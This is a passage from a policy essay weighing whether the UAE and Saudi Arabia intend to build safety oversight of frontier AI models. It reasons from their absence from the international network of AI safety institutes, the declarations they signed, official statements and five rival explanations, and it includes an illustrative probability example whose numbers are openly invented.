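2. Such a state would seek to join the Network, whose members compare their methods of testing.
3. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has joined.
4. So neither means to oversee advanced AI.

A state may not need its own testers, because it could rely on tests done elsewhere, as countries do with medicines. The Saudi drug regulator, for example, has a quicker route for products that American or European regulators have already approved. Riyadh might reasonably see no point in having less experienced staff repeat the work if the British institute has already examined a new model.

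A country that relies on foreign AI safety institutes has less information than a drug regulator that relies on foreign approvals. The regulator still employs people who can read the evidence, and it receives the manufacturer's file. AI safety institutes publish only selected results, and they have little reason to test ALLaM or a Falcon model for the Gulf's benefit. Relying on them is sensible for a country that buys AI services, but much less adequate for one that hosts the training of a new frontier model, which foreign institutes may not have seen yet.

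A state could also want a testing body without wanting to join the Network. Much of the Network's guidance is public, and the American aim of countering "authoritarian influence" may put off a monarchy. The state could instead make a private arrangement with one experienced institute.

The UAE's and Saudi Arabia's absence from the Network shows that they did not seek to join only if the Network admits every country that asks, and there is no reason to think it does. India, for example, is absent despite having an institute, and neither Gulf state had an obvious office to represent it in 2024.

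Neither state has joined, but the institutions that might join are new, so both states may still intend to. The Emirati laboratory is less than a year old, and SDAIA consulted on its Responsible AI Policy only this spring. On the other hand, both governments move quickly when their leaders care about a project. ICAIRE went from a cabinet decision to UNESCO status in under four months, while more than two years have passed since the Seoul summit without either state joining.

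The objections show that the sceptic's conclusion is unproven, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that absence from the Network makes intent somewhat less likely.

### The argument from signing and hosting

A defender of the two governments could argue in the opposite direction:

1. A government signs AI safety texts, or pays for an AI institution, only if it shares their aims.
2. Those aims include safety oversight.
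3. Both states have signed such texts, and Saudi Arabia has built such an institution.
4. So both intend to build safety oversight.

Research on treaties suggests that governments sign some agreements they don't believe in, whether to please a host, to avoid standing out, or because the text requires nothing new of them. Hosting costs more than signing, but as with ICAIRE, governments may spend the money for reasons other than safety.

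Intent is also hard to infer because a government could share every aim of the New Delhi declaration and of ICAIRE and still have no interest in whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The two states have also signed selectively, since neither signed the Paris Call. A defender can claim only that accepting the Seoul ministers' language on severe risk makes intent slightly more likely.

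### An example with invented numbers

Probabilities make it easier to compare the two modest claims. The figures below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose that 90% of the states that intend to build safety oversight sign summit declarations, and that 80% of the states without that intent sign them too. Signing then multiplies the odds of intent by 90/80, or 1.125. Suppose also that 50% of the states with the intent stay outside the Network, compared with 90% of those without it. Absence then multiplies the odds by 50/90, or about 0.56. An observer who began with even odds and applied both figures would reach odds of about 0.63 to 1, or a probability of about 38%.

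Signing is weak evidence of intent because nearly every state signs. Refusing would have been stronger evidence against it. If 10% of the states with the intent refuse and 20% of those without it do, a refusal halves the odds that a state has the intent. But not signing a text that few governments signed is weak evidence too. If 10% of the states with the intent and 2% of those without it had signed the Paris Call, not signing would lower the odds by only 8%.

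The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Signing multiplies the odds by | Absence multiplies the odds by | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.125 | 0.56 | 38% |
| 60% of states without the intent sign, not 80% | 1.5 | 0.56 | 45% |
| 80% of states with the intent stay outside the Network, not 50% | 1.125 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 20% of states with the intent stay outside the Network, not 50% | 1.125 | 0.22 | 20% |
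| The observer starts at 20%, not 50% | 1.125 | 0.56 | 14% |
| The observer starts at 80%, not 50% | 1.125 | 0.56 | 71% |

The starting estimate matters most, and it can't be derived from either fact. Two reasonable people who agree on everything else could reach estimates of 14% and 71% because one began with a low opinion of Gulf governments and the other with a high one.

The Seoul list gives some guidance on what share of states that intend to build oversight stay outside the Network. Fifteen countries outside the EU joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' one, and only Kenya is now a member of the Network. If five of the fifteen, including Kenya, intend to build oversight, then four of those five are outside, and so are all ten of the others. Absence would then multiply the odds of intent by 0.8, and the final probability of intent would be about 47%. The figure of five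 is a guess, but countries like Switzerland and New Zealand make it plausible. For a state in the position of the UAE or Saudi Arabia, absence is probably weaker evidence against intent than the original example implies.

Multiplying the two figures is correct only if, among states with the same intent, signing makes absence neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful, because the organisers at Seoul decided which countries sat with the leaders and which sat with the ministers, and this affected both which text a country could sign and whether it became a founder of the Network.

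But the possible error is limited. If 90% of states sign when they have the intent, and 50% of those with the intent stay outside, then 40% to 50% of them must do both. Among states without the intent, 70% to 80% must do both. The combined multiplier is therefore between 0.5 and 0.71, and the probability is between 33% and 42%.

A government that signs one such declaration will usually sign the next, so the later signatures add almost no new evidence. Counting Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi separately would be a worse mistake, because multiplying the odds by 1.125 for each would raise them by 42%.

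A costly act would change the result far more than any of these adjustments. For example, a government could pay a team to test a state company's models for dangerous abilities and publish the findings. If half the states with the intent did this, and one in twenty of those without it, seeing the act would multiply the odds of intent by ten and raise an observer's estimate from 38% to 86%.

### What the two governments say

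The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) is the fullest Emirati account of the country's aims abroad. It supports international alliances for "governing, securing and developing" AI, and rules that would hold nations accountable for AI tools meant to harm or destabilise others. It also favours "checkpoints" within AI tools so that governments can ensure the tools meet ethical standards, which is close to safety oversight. Joining the Network would have fitted well with its support for alliances.

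In the section on safety, the government gives only two specific examples. They are its Cyber Security Council and its membership of the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Officials published the policy four months after the Seoul summit, and their list of the country's international activities mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul. The omission may have been careless, but it suggests that officials did not consider the summit declarations important when they wrote the policy.

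The UAE government is open about wanting prestige. One objective of its *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* is to improve the country's global standing in technology. Ghaith (2026) reports in *Behind UAE's AI growth is a governance model built to safeguard ethics* that Khaled Alnuaimi of the UAE's National Experts Programme described the charter as non-binding.

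Saudi officials talk more about ethics and leadership. Al-Ghamdi said in December 2024 that the kingdom had made ethics central to its AI work since founding SDAIA in 2019, the Saudi Gazette reported. When Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI, he said the step underscored its leadership in responsible AI, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership*.

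The Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024) emphasised collaborative protocols for AI safety tests. Saudi readers therefore knew that their government had associated itself with international testing, though few would have been able to ask what came of it.

### Five rival explanations

#### Reputation

On this explanation, the two governments take part to look like responsible AI powers. *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, describes the UAE as mainly preoccupied with achieving dominance and strengthening its geopolitical position. There is also evidence from Saudi Arabia, which received recognition at a conference held alongside the 2025 Paris summit for coming 11th in the world in an AI safety index from two Beijing institutes, according to Economy Middle East's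 *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally*.

A government seeking a good reputation would probably favour broad declarations, large forums and rankings, and avoid tests whose results might embarrass it. Both states fit this pattern fairly well. But membership of the Network would be an easy way to improve a reputation, so a desire for prestige does not by itself explain why they are not members.

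#### Shaping the agenda

A second possibility is that the two states want international discussion to focus on ethics and development, where they have more to contribute and less to lose. Middle East AI News called ICAIRE a soft power play aimed at shaping governance standards. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Saudi Arabia as presenting the views of the G20's non-Western members, and the UAE as a champion of the technology industry and of diverse views on governance.

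Such a state should put its effort into bodies with a wide membership and a broad subject, and Saudi Arabia has done so. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* reports that SDAIA joined the network to learn from foreign specialists. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya urge global collaboration on AI capacity building network* reports that the two countries have together promoted a UN-endorsed network of AI training centres. Saudi officials therefore have good contacts with Kenya, the one country that joined the safety institutes' Network from outside the leaders' group, and could have asked it how to get in.

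#### Deference to American suppliers

Both states depend on the United States for chips, so they may avoid safety commitments that Washington dislikes. The UAE Embassy in Washington seems to regard the relationship as a partnership. It has said that joining Pax Silica reinforced "a core principle" that the UAE shares with the United States, and it welcomed President Trump's AI Action Plan. A policy brief from the College of Europe (2026) describes the risk of parts of the Arab region becoming dependent on a few outside providers.

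Deference to the United States does not explain all of these choices. In February 2025 the UAE signed the Paris summit statement that the United States rejected. Its choices have been closer to American ones since it joined Pax Silica in January 2026. It signed the San Francisco Declaration and, like the United States, stayed out of the Paris Call. But the United States belongs to the Network, so deference could explain the UAE's absence only if American officials preferred to keep it out, and there is no public sign of that.

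#### Lack of capacity

The two states may simply lack people who can test advanced models. The "critical gap" that MBRSG, the Dubai school, saw in the UAE's leadership on AI security may be partly a shortage of such people. SDAIA's hope that joining the UNESCO network would improve its supervision implies a similar shortage in Saudi Arabia. According to Alnuaimi, the UAE most urgently needs AI specialists in cyber security, defence, national security, logistics and energy. An evaluation team would have to compete with these sectors for staff.

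A state short of skills should be hiring and training evaluators and welcoming any chance to learn from experienced institutes. Money would not be much of an obstacle for either government. The UAE also has an AI university and a research institute that builds its own models, so lack of capacity is a better excuse for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE.

#### Not being asked

The most important explanation may simply be that nobody seems to have invited either Gulf state, and that the members have not created the associate and observer places that Adan and colleagues proposed.

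The UAE and Saudi Arabia mostly resemble the other outsiders on the Seoul list, as they would if the lack of an invitation were the only reason for their absence. But that does not explain why neither has publicly named a body that could take up a place, or why neither has started testing frontier models for severe risks on its own, which requires nobody's permission.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they predict the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances. Two events would help to tell them apart.

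| Explanation | If the Network offered a place | If a state company's model proved dangerous in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Accept, announce it widely and contribute little | Keep the result quiet |
| Shaping the agenda | Accept and press for work on language, culture and access | Prefer to discuss general principles |
| Deference | Ask Washington first | Tell American partners before anyone else |
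| Lack of capacity | Accept and ask for training | Ask a foreign institute for help |
| Not being asked | Accept and send a working team | Act on it and share the findings with members |

### The UAE

The UAE has done more than Saudi Arabia that directly concerns testing, through its laboratory and G42's promise to stop developing any model it cannot secure. Some people close to government also support AI safety. MBRSG runs an initiative on advanced AI risk, *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argued for a multinational approach to regulation in *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), three days after the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration.

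Most of what the state itself has paid for, including the laboratory, concerns security. The government has not publicly answered the proposal for a safety institute in more than a year. The evidence indicates that the state firmly intends to keep AI systems secure, but only that it may intend to examine frontier models for severe harm.

It is also unclear whose intent these choices show. Al Olama may be sincere about AI risk, but Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, the company that runs the computers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper about whether the United States could reassure its rivals over powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a state's intentions can change when its officials are replaced or revise their aims. They add that a loss that seems large now may look trivial beside what advanced AI could later bring. G42 made its promise in February 2025, three months before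 the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Breaking it would be embarrassing, but the company now has much more to gain from releasing a powerful model.

Of the five explanations, reputation, deference and the lack of an invitation fit the UAE best. The UAE probably does not intend to build safety oversight, but a small step would change that judgement, such as the government asking the laboratory to hire biologists and test a Falcon model before its next release.

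### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's choices are more consistent. SDAIA has led nearly all of the work, and most of it concerns responsible use of AI within a country. The pattern fits a government that wants to shape the discussion of ethics and supervise the AI its own ministries and companies use.

There is very little sign that Saudi Arabia intends to examine frontier models. No Saudi body is known to test them, and Humain has made no pledge like G42's. Lack of capacity partly explains this. Saudi Arabia currently seems less likely than the UAE to intend to build safety oversight of frontier AI.

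The draft Responsible AI Policy could reverse that order, because it would let SDAIA hold back high-risk systems, a power that nobody has publicly proposed for the Emirati laboratory. Adopting the policy would commit the Saudi government to little, since it could leave the rule unused. Applying it to Humain would be a costly signal in Fearon's sense, because SDAIA would be delaying the products of a company the crown prince founded, which a government that cared only about its reputation would have no reason to do.
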